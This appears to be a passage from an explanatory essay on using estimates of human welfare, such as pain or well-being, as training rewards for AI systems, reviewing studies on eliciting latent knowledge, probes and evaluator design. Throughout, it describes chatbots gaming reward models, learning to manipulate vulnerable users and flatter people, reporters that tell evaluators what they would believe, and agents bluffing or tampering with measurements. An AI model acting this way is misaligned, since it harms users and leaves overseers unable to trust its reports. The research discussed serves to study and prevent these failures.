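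The team then trained two judges of its own. The first was given only the reply and was right 91% of the time, both on ordinary examples and on the ones that had fooled the earlier judge. The second was also given the preceding conversation, and was right 89% of the time on ordinary examples but only 31% on the difficult ones. Despite its lower accuracy, only the second judge was usable for training. When Zhang and colleagues used the first as a reward, the chatbot learned to write natural-sounding replies that made no sense in context.

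The reward for empathy also had an unexpected effect. A judge called WorldPM, which gives each reply a single score, picked the better of two replies in 98% of test cases. A second judge, which writes out its reasoning and compares the reply with a reference answer, did so in 93%. But WorldPM gave long replies higher scores, and early in training the chatbot's replies grew to the maximum length within a few steps. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to WorldPM's training examples, in which the better reply was usually the longer one. The second judge did not cause this runaway growth.

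Two attempts to repair WorldPM delayed the hacking but did not prevent it. When WorldPM compared each reply with a reference answer, the hacking began after about 4,000 training samples instead of 3,000. Replacing the graded reward with a yes-or-no reward also delayed it.

These results matter for any welfare estimator that developers intend to use as a reward. Its test-set accuracy is averaged over the kinds of conversation people and chatbots have already had, and the mistakes a chatbot learns to exploit may be too rare in those conversations to affect the average.

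Zhang and colleagues criticise the framework behind RLVER's simulator for having the same model play the user and assign the score. In their evaluation, one model plays the user without knowing the scoring rules, so it cannot adapt its lines to them. Another model steers the story, and Gemini 2.5 Pro does the scoring. Echo-N1 succeeded in 14 of 30 scenarios, and the model it was trained from succeeded in none. But the user's distress is still a set of numbers produced by a language model. Gemini had also written the reference answers for the empathy training, so a preference peculiar to Gemini could have influenced both the training and the scores.

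### Training on users' approval

Users can supply the reward by rating replies. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) tested the effects of training on such ratings, using simulated users so that nobody would be harmed. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception to get good ratings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to recognise those users and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

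It may seem odd that such a small group should matter, but a policy can respond differently to different people. If a share $w_k$ of users is of type $k$, the expected reward is

$$\sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{E}[r \mid k]$$

and a policy that can tell the types apart maximises each term separately. A small $w_k$ means that the model gets less practice with that group. It does not change which behaviour earns the most from them. It also makes the behaviour harder to find: an auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

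A milder case occurred with real users in 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped to weaken the signal that had been limiting flattery. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the episode as a sign that flattery is not a rare accident when developers optimise for short-term approval. They also cite experiments in which flattering models made people more dependent on the AI and less inclined to act considerately towards others.

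A thumbs-up records whether someone liked a reply. That makes it a poor estimate of welfare, and nobody at OpenAI presented it as one. A better estimator might detect that a user who likes hearing that their ex is entirely to blame is also becoming more bitter. To build one, developers would need to know how people fare after the conversation ends.

### How people fare after talking to a chatbot

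In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), Heffner and colleagues had 334 people talk to a chatbot and 193 write journal entries on the same assigned topics. Right afterwards, the chatbot group reported being happier than the journal group, especially when the topic was a negative one such as guilt. On negative topics, people's messages to the chatbot also gradually took on its more positive tone. An estimator that reads messages would register this as an improvement, but it couldn't distinguish someone who feels better from someone who is matching the chatbot's tone.

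In a longer study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice with a daily personal topic, a daily impersonal topic or a free choice of topic. Participants reported their loneliness (from 1 to 4), how much they socialised (0 to 5) and their emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5). They also answered questions about problematic use, such as compulsive use that harms other parts of life.

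The table gives regression coefficients for three of these outcomes at the end of the trial, adjusted for each person's starting level. A positive coefficient means a worse outcome. The last three rows also adjust for how long people used the chatbot.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| More daily use | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
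| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

The assigned conditions made little difference, whereas the coefficient for a participant's initial loneliness was 0.88. People who used the chatbot more also socialised less, but they chose how much to use it, and lonely people may have talked to it more. On average, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues can't tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the time of year, caused these changes.

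Even so, the trial shows how much depends on what a developer rewards. Personal topics went with slightly more loneliness but less dependence, so whether they count as a success depends on which outcome is measured. A developer who rewarded time spent would favour the engaging voice, which people used for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Rewarding empathetic responses would instead lead the developer to favour text, since language-model classifiers found such responses in 47% of the text chatbot's messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. Yet people who used text ended up lonelier and more dependent than those who used either voice, after adjusting for time spent.

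Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, report on the same trial and on more than three million ordinary ChatGPT conversations. They used 25 classifiers to detect signs of loneliness, dependence and other emotional content. In a preliminary sample of ordinary use, most of the classifiers were set off three to ten times as often by voice conversations as by text. In the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, the text chatbot's messages set off the classifiers more often than those of either voice chatbot. The likely explanation is that people who choose voice differ from those who choose text, or use it for different things. An estimator trained on ordinary use could therefore treat voice itself as a sign of emotional need.

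Among the 10% of participants who used ChatGPT most in the trial, socialising fell, while dependence and problematic use rose. The most common condition in this group was the engaging voice with a free choice of topic. In ordinary use, too, a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues the classifiers detected. As in the simulations by Williams and Carroll, an average over all users would give little information about the people most at risk.

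*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Some discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and 75% of them later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the figure was still 60% for serious problems and high-stakes recommendations. Participants rated their well-being right after the conversation and again two weeks later, when those who had asked for advice were no better off than those who had just had a casual conversation.

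*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified. If people can judge whether advice is well argued but still don't benefit from it, rewarding a chatbot for advice that people accept would mostly teach it to argue well.

### Rewarding how people fare weeks later

Anderson and colleagues propose that AI companies offer at least one optional mode optimised for long-term well-being instead of immediate approval. Users would choose whether the AI should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them, and could always overrule it. Companies would judge the mode by outcomes days or weeks later, such as less regret, progress towards a goal or better relationships. Users who agreed would answer follow-up questions, some of which could come from established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with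 Life Scale.

The difficulty is what reinforcement-learning researchers call credit assignment. Over a month, someone may exchange hundreds of messages with a chatbot, change jobs and catch the flu, and then give a single answer about how satisfied they are. The training algorithm has to work out which messages contributed to that answer. The effect of any one change in the chatbot's behaviour is likely to be small compared with everything else that happened. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two versions of a chatbot, a trial needs roughly

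$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people for each version. If flattery raises immediate ratings by half a standard deviation, 63 people per version are enough to show it. If it lowers well-being a month later by a twentieth of a standard deviation, it takes about 6,300. A training process that receives both signals will learn to flatter long before it learns why it shouldn't.

Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to build a longer-term training signal, which require very different amounts of resources. The least demanding is to reward features of individual replies that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging someone to consider another person's point of view, or offering support without endorsing their version of events. Researchers would first have to check that these features predict outcomes that matter. They would be checking this on chatbots that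 hadn't been trained to produce the features, so the results might not hold after training, when a chatbot can learn to ask routinely how the other person might see things.

A more expensive option is a model that predicts the eventual outcome from the conversation so far. This is a welfare estimator again, and whether it can be fooled profitably depends on how developers use it. Let $\Phi(s_t)$ be the prediction after turn $t$. In a method called potential-based shaping, which Anderson and colleagues mention, each turn earns an extra $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Over $T$ turns, nearly everything cancels:

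$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If developers set the final prediction to zero and reward the real outcome instead, the predictions add only $-\Phi(s_0)$ to the total reward, which the chatbot can't influence. A flattering reply that raises the prediction at turn five gets extra reward then, but after discounting, the chatbot loses the same amount by the end. The predictions therefore speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. This protection only works if developers measure the real outcome of each conversation. If they skip the follow-up and reward the last prediction, the chatbot can get more reward by fooling the predictor.

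The most demanding option is to compare conversations over their full course and prefer those that ended in less regret or greater clarity, which requires waiting to see how they end. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's mixed signals mean anything. Each time, the chatbot offers the comforting answer that the other person is probably just busy, and no single reply is clearly wrong. After some weeks the person may wish they had seen the truth sooner, and only a comparison over the whole period would count that regret against the chatbot.

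Asking later does make some tricks harder. A follow-up answer is the sum of a real benefit, a distortion and noise, so waiting helps if the distortion fades faster than the benefit. The pleasure of a compliment may be gone by the next morning, and a muscle relaxant wears off. Meanwhile, the person collects evidence that the chatbot doesn't control, such as whether the romantic interest ever calls. But real benefits can also fade as people get used to improvements in their lives, so a longer wait isn't always better.

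The delayed answer is still an observation, though, and a chatbot that someone talks to every day has weeks to influence it. It could keep telling the person how much progress they have made, or persuade them that nothing better was possible. Regret seems particularly easy to influence, because it depends on what people believe would have happened if they had chosen differently.

The chatbot could also influence who answers. In the 28-day trial, only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited met the requirements for completion, even with a payment of $100. Suppose half of a chatbot's users have a well-being of 8 out of 10 and the other half have 4, so the true average is 6. If 60% of the happier group and 30% of the unhappier group respond to the follow-up, the measured average is 6.7. If the chatbot then annoys unhappy users so much that only 10% of them respond, the measured average rises to 7.4,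 though nobody is better off. This is a version of Hibbard's objection that an AI rewarded for average happiness could raise it by killing unhappy people, but here they only have to stop responding.

How hard a delayed outcome is to manipulate depends less on the delay than on how much of the outcome lies outside the chatbot's influence. A chatbot can more easily inflate someone's reported satisfaction with their family life than change whether they are still in contact with their sister. But contact is a cruder measure of how they are doing, and some people are better off without it. Anderson and colleagues suggest using follow-ups for evaluation first and for training only once researchers have validated them. Developers could also keep some outcomes out of training permanently as a check. If training on reported regret lowers it, but users' friends and family see no change, the training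 has probably changed how people answer the question.

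## Why correct labels do not settle what the estimator has learned

Some patients can't say how they feel now and won't be able to in a month. For them, developers might use what a model has already inferred. A model that predicts how a patient will move, sleep and look tomorrow probably represents whether the patient is in pain today. To base rewards on that belief, developers need a way to read it. The obvious way is to train a second model on cases where people know the right answer. In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues explain how this could fail even if every label is correct.

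### Two reporters that fit the same labels

The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that an AI operates to protect a diamond. The AI uses a predictor, a model that takes camera images and a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for a sequence whose forecast video people would approve of. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture in front of the lens. The forecast video would still show a diamond, but the predictor could hardly have forecast it correctly without representing the fake or the picture in some form.

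Christiano and colleagues call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). They add a reporter, an extra part that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" from the predictor's internal state. They imagine training it on cases where a weak AI operates the vault in ways people can follow, including some obvious attempts at tampering. People answer questions about these cases, and the reporter learns to give the same answers. They hope it will keep answering correctly when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow.

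At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator works out what the predictor's internal state implies and puts it into human terms. A human simulator uses the internal state only to reconstruct the video and the list of actions, then answers as a person who had seen them would.

In a hospital, the predictor would forecast what cameras and monitors record after the AI carer acts, and the reporter would answer whether the patient is in pain. Write $z$ for the predictor's internal state and $v(z)$ for the video and actions it contains. The direct translator returns

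$$P(\text{pain} \mid z)$$

and the human simulator returns

$$P_{\text{nurse}}(\text{pain} \mid v(z))$$

which is the probability a nurse would assign after watching the video and reading the list of actions. Suppose nurses label only cases they can judge with confidence, as in the top two rows of this table.

| Case | Is the patient in pain? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
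| Grimaces and says the leg hurts | Yes | Pain | Pain |
| Walks about and jokes | No | No pain | No pain |
| Face slack from a drug whose effects nurses don't know | Yes | Pain | No pain |

The reporters differ only in the bottom row, which the training data leave out. If the developers get the human simulator and use its answers as a reward, the carer is rewarded for giving the drug, just as it was with an external estimator that watched the patient's face. The predictor's internal state may represent the patient's pain perfectly accurately, but the reward doesn't depend on that representation.

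Pain is also a harder subject than the diamond. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to questions with unambiguous answers about concrete things, and they point out that camera tampering is not "philosophically fraught". Whether a patient's leg hurts is usually clear enough to qualify, but whether someone is suffering, or faring badly overall, is often too ambiguous. Christiano and colleagues also set aside subtle manipulation. If successful, the reporter they want would distinguish people who are safe from people who look happy on camera but are dead. It might not reveal that a skilled persuader had talked someone into being content.

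### Why label errors favour the human simulator

Now suppose that the nurses, who have so far made no mistakes, label 10,000 video clips and in 300 of them mark a stoical patient in pain as comfortable. A direct translator that is always right about pain will differ from the labels on those 300 clips, while a human simulator that reproduces the nurses' judgement will match all 10,000. Training therefore favours the simulator, which scores higher the better it models the nurses' blind spot.

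Random slips favour neither reporter, because neither can predict them. The damage comes from mistakes with a pattern.

Christiano and colleagues regard label errors as a serious but secondary problem, because training can produce a human simulator even when every label is correct. They suggest several repairs. Developers could penalise an answer only when people confidently judge some alternative to be better, so that arbitrary differences in wording don't count against an honest reporter. They could train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, and drop the case if the labeller becomes unsure. They could also find the few examples that push the reporter most strongly towards simulation, and relabel or discard them. How much error training can tolerate depends on how much data it needs. If 10,000 examples are enough to learn the direct translator, an error rate well below one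 in 10,000 should be safe. If it takes a billion, the rate has to be around $10^{-9}$, which they think people could reach with enough care and paranoia.

That may be possible for labels about diamonds, but it is much harder for labels about pain, since even the raters in the nursing-home trial by Mak and colleagues often disagreed about mild pain. An AI critic could remind a nurse that some patients hide pain, and the nurse might then mark many more cases as unsure. But the cases the nurse was still sure about would be mostly the obvious ones, like the top two rows of the table, which can't be used to tell the two reporters apart.

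### Labels from people who know more

Training could also include cases where the labeller knows something an observer doesn't. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people who watch the video, and then label the result. In a hospital, a doctor might use an unfamiliar but harmless way to relax a volunteer's face during a painful heat test, and record that the volunteer was in pain. A reporter that imitates an ordinary nurse would get this case wrong, so training would correct it.

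Training might correct the reporter in the wrong direction, turning it into a simulator of a more careful human, one who checks for every trick doctors know about, rather than a direct translator. It would answer correctly whenever a doctor could have thought of the trick, but it would still fail if the carer hid pain in a way that lies outside human medicine. No doctor could have staged that case for the training set.

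AI assistants could help people learn more medicine and stage more cases. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that such assistants would be honest and effective, but object that this approach could take too many resources. The predictor learns through gradient descent, the automatic adjustment of a network's numbers to reduce its errors, while people learn by forming and testing explanations. There is no guarantee that both methods reach the same facts with the same effort. A network might predict how a drug affects expression long before anyone, even with assistants, could explain why. Developers would then have to spend far more on understanding the predictor than on building it, and a competitor who skipped that step would be ahead.

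"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" holds reporters to the same worst-case standard as extra sensors, because a method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart people may break down with little warning. A hospital that can accept a weaker standard needs to know how often training produces a human simulator in practice.

### Honest answers and true answers

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the argument mathematically. They represent the world as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects, in which some variables are an agent's decisions and others are its reward. They use one diagram, $\mathcal{M}^*$, for how the world works and another, $\mathcal{M}^A$, for how the agent believes it works.

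An answer about a variable $Y$ is truthful if it gives the actual value of $Y$. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most likely after observing $o$. So the answer $y$ is honest if

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid o) \ge \Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every } \hat{y}$$

Someone can be honest but not truthful for different reasons. Suppose a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly report an offside and he rules accordingly, he is honest but not truthful, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but he overrules a correct report because he falsely believes that someone has bribed them. He is also honest, but his ruling is wrong because of his false belief.

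Developers usually can't observe a model's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty directly, but they can reward true answers wherever they know the truth. Friedl and colleagues show that this often has the same effect as rewarding honesty. If a sufficiently capable agent's observations are enough to determine the truth, the agent will believe it, so its honest answers will be the true ones. An uncertain agent rewarded for being right also does best by giving its best guess.

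*Spilling the Beans* (2025) shows that correct labels can do little to teach honesty when developers choose the wrong training cases. The method trains language models to admit that an answer they have just given was false, in the hope that they will then also be honest about hidden objectives. One version of the training set used very hard questions that the model got wrong ten times out of ten, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time, so it presumably believed that answer. Training the model to make admissions that were true but contradicted its belief removed most of the gain in honesty elsewhere. Much of the gain came back when the admissions were false but matched its belief.

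Engineers often collect extra labels for the cases their model gets wrong, which can cause problems in a welfare estimator. Suppose the model is confident that a group of patients is comfortable, and engineers later learn from interviews that they were in pain. Training the predictor on these cases could improve its beliefs, but training only the reporter on them could teach it to contradict the predictor instead of translating the predictor's beliefs.

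### Two theorems about the evaluator

Friedl and colleagues call whoever or whatever judges the answers in training the evaluator, which could be a nurse, a panel or a piece of software. The agent's reward is 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. They call an agent that always gives the evaluator's answer an evaluation simulator, a generalisation of the human simulator.

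Theorem 5.1 shows that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Mistakes are learnable when, for some observations, the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. An agent is robustly capable if it earns the most reward possible across the range of conditions considered. Suppose the drug log makes it 80% likely that a patient is in pain, but a nurse who looks only at the face has a 30% chance of recording pain. If the agent earns 1 for matching the nurse's record and 0 otherwise, answering "pain" earns 0.3 on average and answering "no pain" earns 0.7, so a robustly capable agent answers "no pain".

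This follows almost directly from the reward. It is harder to show that the agent believes otherwise and isn't simply mistaken. Friedl and colleagues do so using an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt: an agent that performs nearly optimally under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a nearly accurate causal model of it. The agent therefore has the information that the patient is in pain and answers "no pain" anyway.

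Random mistakes don't have this effect on a best guess. If the nurse sees the truth but records the opposite one time in ten, the probability of a "pain" label is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, and "pain" is still the better guess. But an estimator that reports probabilities would learn to report 74% instead of 80%.

Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the evaluator is right throughout training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. The theorem also assumes that the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it might produce any agent that performs optimally in training. Under these assumptions, the method might produce an evaluation simulator.

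The proof compares two goals, telling the truth and matching the evaluator. The evaluator is always right in training, so the answer most likely to be true is also the one the evaluator is most likely to approve, and any behaviour that is best for one goal is best for the other. An agent that pursues the goal of matching the evaluator everywhere, with perfect skill, gets full marks in training. Nothing in its behaviour there distinguishes it from an honest agent, so an indifferent method does not rule it out. Outside training, when the evaluator would be wrong, the agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer. The developers can detect this only if they know that the evaluator is wrong in that case, and if they knew that, they could have included the case in the training set.

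### How much the theorems rule out

Theorem 5.2 rules out a guarantee that training will succeed, but it gives no estimate of how often training goes wrong. Friedl and colleagues derive it from a lemma about any two goals that call for the same behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere, and one could use that lemma to raise the same worry about nearly everything a machine learns. A network that seems to recognise cats in photographs might be recognising whatever its labellers would call a cat, and its training data would not distinguish the two. People use such networks anyway, because experience suggests that they usually generalise well enough to similar photographs.

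A solution would have to break the condition of indifference, and real training methods aren't indifferent. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, so if "is in pain" were simpler for a network to compute than "would look in pain to a nurse", this tendency would favour the direct translator. Developers can also add penalties meant to favour it. Or they can give feedback on the network's internal activity and not only its behaviour, which Friedl and colleagues list among the directions they hope others will pursue.

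Some evidence suggests that the natural tendency does help. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels and corrected some of their mistakes. It corrected more when it had first trained on related material without labels, which may have made the relevant concept more prominent. The correction was still partial, and Harris and colleagues suspect that systematic errors persist when a simple rule, such as agreeing with the user, is enough to copy them. If they are right, a welfare estimator might keep the error of treating a calm face as the absence of pain, because that rule is also very simple.

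The theorems have other limits. Theorem 5.1 assumes that the agent's answer doesn't change anything else that affects its reward. This can fail on a hospital ward, where a report of pain may lead a nurse to give morphine and then see a patient in less pain than the report described. Both theorems cover agents that assert a single value, not agents that report probabilities. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers share the same variables, so that "pain" already refers to something in the agent's model. If the agent's model uses different variables, it isn't clear what an honest answer about pain would be.

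### Detectors and probes on problems with known answers

Several groups have built small versions of the problem to test whether training tends to produce translators or simulators. Each had to choose a task on which people could establish the right answer, withhold that answer from the method, and then use it to score the result.

The measurement tampering datasets by Roger and colleagues copy the structure of the vault. Each has a trusted part, where every measurement is accurate, and an untrusted part, where tampering sometimes falsifies all the measurements. For the programs that guard a diamond, the team wrote 29 simple kinds of action that never produce tampering and 76 that can. In another dataset, on whether a function is correct, the trusted part contains only functions of four lines or fewer. The simplest method, which Christiano and colleagues start from, is to train on trusted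 cases and hope that what the model learns carries over to untrusted ones.

That hope failed on a dataset of stories written by GPT-4, in which an AI has to reach a profit target and sometimes deceives the auditors instead. A probe trained on simple, trusted stories ranked faked successes above real ones more often than chance. The team deliberately made the task hard by including many untrusted stories in which the AI really does make the money, but by hacking or forgery, so that these successes superficially resemble tampering.

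The stories don't describe real events, so Roger and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether the money was really in the account and treated its answer as the truth. They also used the hidden answers to decide which detection methods to feature in the paper. That is normal in research, but a hospital choosing among pain estimators for patients who can't speak would have no hidden answers to guide its choice.

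Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) got more encouraging results in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each model answers correctly when the name Alice appears in a question but makes a systematic mistake when the name is Bob. For example, when an addition problem contains Bob's name, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

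The team then trained probes on the models' internal activations, using only Alice's easiest questions, and tested them on Bob's hardest. A probe trained on Alice's questions could learn to track either the correct answer or the model's output, because for her the two are the same. They differ on Bob's questions, so the test can show which one the probe tracks. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. A probe that had learned Bob's errors scored 0.53, and one with access to correct answers scored 0.87. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79, about three-quarters of the way from 0.53 to 0.87. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method closed 89% of the gap.

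So probes that could have learned the model's output mostly learned the truth, though this depended on the layer. Probes on the middle layers tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues propose using the earliest layer whose probe does nearly as well as the best one on familiar questions. Applying this rule doesn't require the correct answers to Bob's questions, but they used those answers to develop it, since they arrived at it partly by seeing which layers worked.

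A larger reason for caution about applying this to pain is that nobody can fine-tune an estimator on correct labels for suffering. The models contained a record of the right answers because the team had fine-tuned them on correct labels whenever Alice was in the question. An estimator trained only on nurses' judgements may contain no separate record of the truth for a probe to find. The best method also recovered less of the gap after full fine-tuning (69% on average) than after a light form of fine-tuning that changes a network only slightly (76%).

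Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's answers without identifying the correct ones. They recorded the network's normal activity on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual, which separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a wider range of such detectors. They found that some did very well on particular tasks but none worked across all models and tasks, and they recommend using such detectors only where little is at stake. On a ward, a detector like this would be useful if it flagged a slack face, but it might equally flag a patient with a rare illness and no pain.

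In a related test, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without using it (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025). The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. The team recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. They knew they had succeeded because they had chosen the word.

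### Learning without human labels

If human labels teach a model to imitate humans, one could try doing without them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents internal coherence maximization, a method in which a language model labels a dataset by itself. The method searches for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another. Without a human labeller, the model has no particular person to simulate, so the labels should reflect a distinction it already makes.

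It is hard to know which distinction the method has found. In one test, the researchers pretended to prefer any poem that mentions the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing. This was inevitable, since the model had no way to know about the preference, but it shows that the method depends on the concept already being prominent in the model. If the developers want a different concept, looking for coherent labels won't find it.

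In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of these methods, along with methods that train a model on easy labelled cases in the hope that it will generalise to hard ones. They made the tasks inconvenient in ways that real problems often are.

The first change added a feature more prominent than truth. In one task, the models had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem, while a character in the prompt endorsed one at random. In another, they had to judge whether political statements were accurate, and most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. The second change made nearly all the training examples belong to one class, for example 99% harmless computer commands and 1% malicious ones. The third mixed mathematics problems with statements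 of political values, which have no agreed answer, to check whether the methods were suitably less confident about the political statements. No method did reliably well on any of the three. Combining methods helped somewhat, but not consistently.

Estimating suffering would involve all of these difficulties at once. Visible distress is probably more prominent than suffering in any model's data. On a well-run ward, most patients are fairly comfortable most of the time. For some of the patients who matter most, such as people who are barely conscious, there may be no agreement about what they feel. Canavan and colleagues could measure the failures because they had correct labels for their test questions.

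### Describing a better evaluator

Evaluation-conditioned training, which Harris and colleagues introduced in August 2026, is based on the assumption that the model will learn to satisfy an evaluator. During training, each prompt includes a description of whoever is giving the feedback, including their weaknesses. When the model is in use, developers replace this with a description of an ideal evaluator. If the method works, the model attributes the flaws in its training to the flawed evaluators and behaves as the ideal one would want.

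In their arithmetic experiment, a small language model checked a user's answer to a one-digit sum. The reward for approving a wrong answer was $s$, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the reward for rejecting one was always 1. Each prompt gave the evaluator's "suggestibility", a percentage that rose with $s$ and stayed between 33% and 100% in training. For the test, the researchers set it to 0%.

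| Training | Rate of approving wrong sums | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Randomly mismatched descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The improvement is large but uneven. In six of nine training runs the model learned to respond strongly to the description, while in the other three it stayed sycophantic and approved whatever the user had written.

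Averaged over training, approving a wrong answer received a reward of 1, the same as rejecting it, so the reward gave a model without descriptions no push toward rejecting wrong answers. A model with descriptions could learn that rejecting wrong answers brought more reward at any suggestibility below about 67%, where $s$ is less than 1. At 0%, it only had to extend this pattern. The training software could provide the pattern because it had the correct answer to every sum. For a welfare estimator to learn the same pattern, some of its evaluators would have to know when a calm-looking patient is in pain.

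The other experiment had no right answers of this kind. Harris and colleagues trained a model on political texts written from four partisan viewpoints, each with a description of the viewpoint, and then asked it to write from an unbiased viewpoint. A language model judged 64.8% of the pairs of responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without descriptions. Before any of this training, the model scored 82.0%, so adding descriptions prevented less than half of the drop caused by the biased texts. The judge was also closely related to the model that wrote those texts, and Harris and colleagues treat the results as evidence only of the effect's direction.

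Harris and colleagues raise the hardest objection themselves, which is that a model may treat a description as a clue to which real evaluator is behind it, and ignore a description that doesn't fit any of them. On a ward, the training descriptions might include "a nurse who sees only the face" and "a nurse who has talked to the patient in private". In use, the description would be something like "someone who knows exactly how the patient feels", but no such person has ever labelled the data. The model might still make sensible use of that description, as Harris and colleagues expect to some extent, or it might answer as the best available nurse would.

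### When people can check only one kind of answer

We may be able to confirm pain but not rule it out, whereas most proposals treat an answer as either checkable or not. If a patient's pain disappears after a test dose and returns when the drug wears off, it is fairly well confirmed. The same test can't confirm that a silent patient feels nothing.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a similar imbalance in computer code. A model earns $b$ for declaring a program correct, which the checker can't verify, and $r$ for producing an input that exposes a bug, which it can. If the model finds such an input with probability $p$, an honest attempt on a faulty program is worth $pr$ and a bluff is worth $b$. What matters is therefore the ratio

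$$\frac{pr}{b}$$

with $p$ measured before training. In experiments on logic problems, code and school mathematics, no run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing. Runs slightly below 1 could also stay honest if the model got better at finding bugs quickly enough, which is the race in the title.

Suppose a carer gets a reward of 1 for reporting that a patient is comfortable and 2 for each pain that a test confirms, and that it confirms 30% of real pains. The expected reward for reporting a real pain is then 0.6, so its ratio to the reward for reporting comfort is also 0.6, and the carer will probably learn to report comfort. Raising the reward for confirmed pain fixes this but leads to false alarms. At a ratio of 3, both code models in the study declared about half of all correct programs faulty. A carer that made the same error would give test doses to many patients who feel fine.

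Bottman and Oblomkov also report a result that bears on ELK. They fitted a probe to the model on one of the logic tasks before reinforcement learning began. After training had taught the model to bluff, the probe could still read the right answer from its activations, so learning to give false reports hadn't erased the information. But fitting the probe was easy because a computer could work out the answers to the logic problems.

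### Testing a pain reporter against patients who can speak

Mallen and colleagues explain that every test of this kind uses such material because, where even experts struggle, researchers would have "no source of ground truth against which to measure progress". Researchers usually work around this by sandwiching, in which they pick a task that experts can judge and let the method use only labels from people who know less.

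Something similar is possible for pain. Developers could film patients who are able to speak, have nurses label the videos without sound, and keep the patients' own reports out of training. Where nurse and patient disagree, a human simulator should match the nurse's label. If the reporter regularly matched the patient's report instead, that would be good evidence that it had learned more than its labellers' habits. None of the experiments described here used this design.

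Even if the reporter's answers matched what patients say, that wouldn't show that it had learned to track pain, because it could be predicting what patients would say if someone asked. If a stoical patient would understate the pain, such a reporter would understate it too, and checking its answer against the patient's own report, the only check available, wouldn't reveal the error.

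## Finding suffering in a model that divides the world differently

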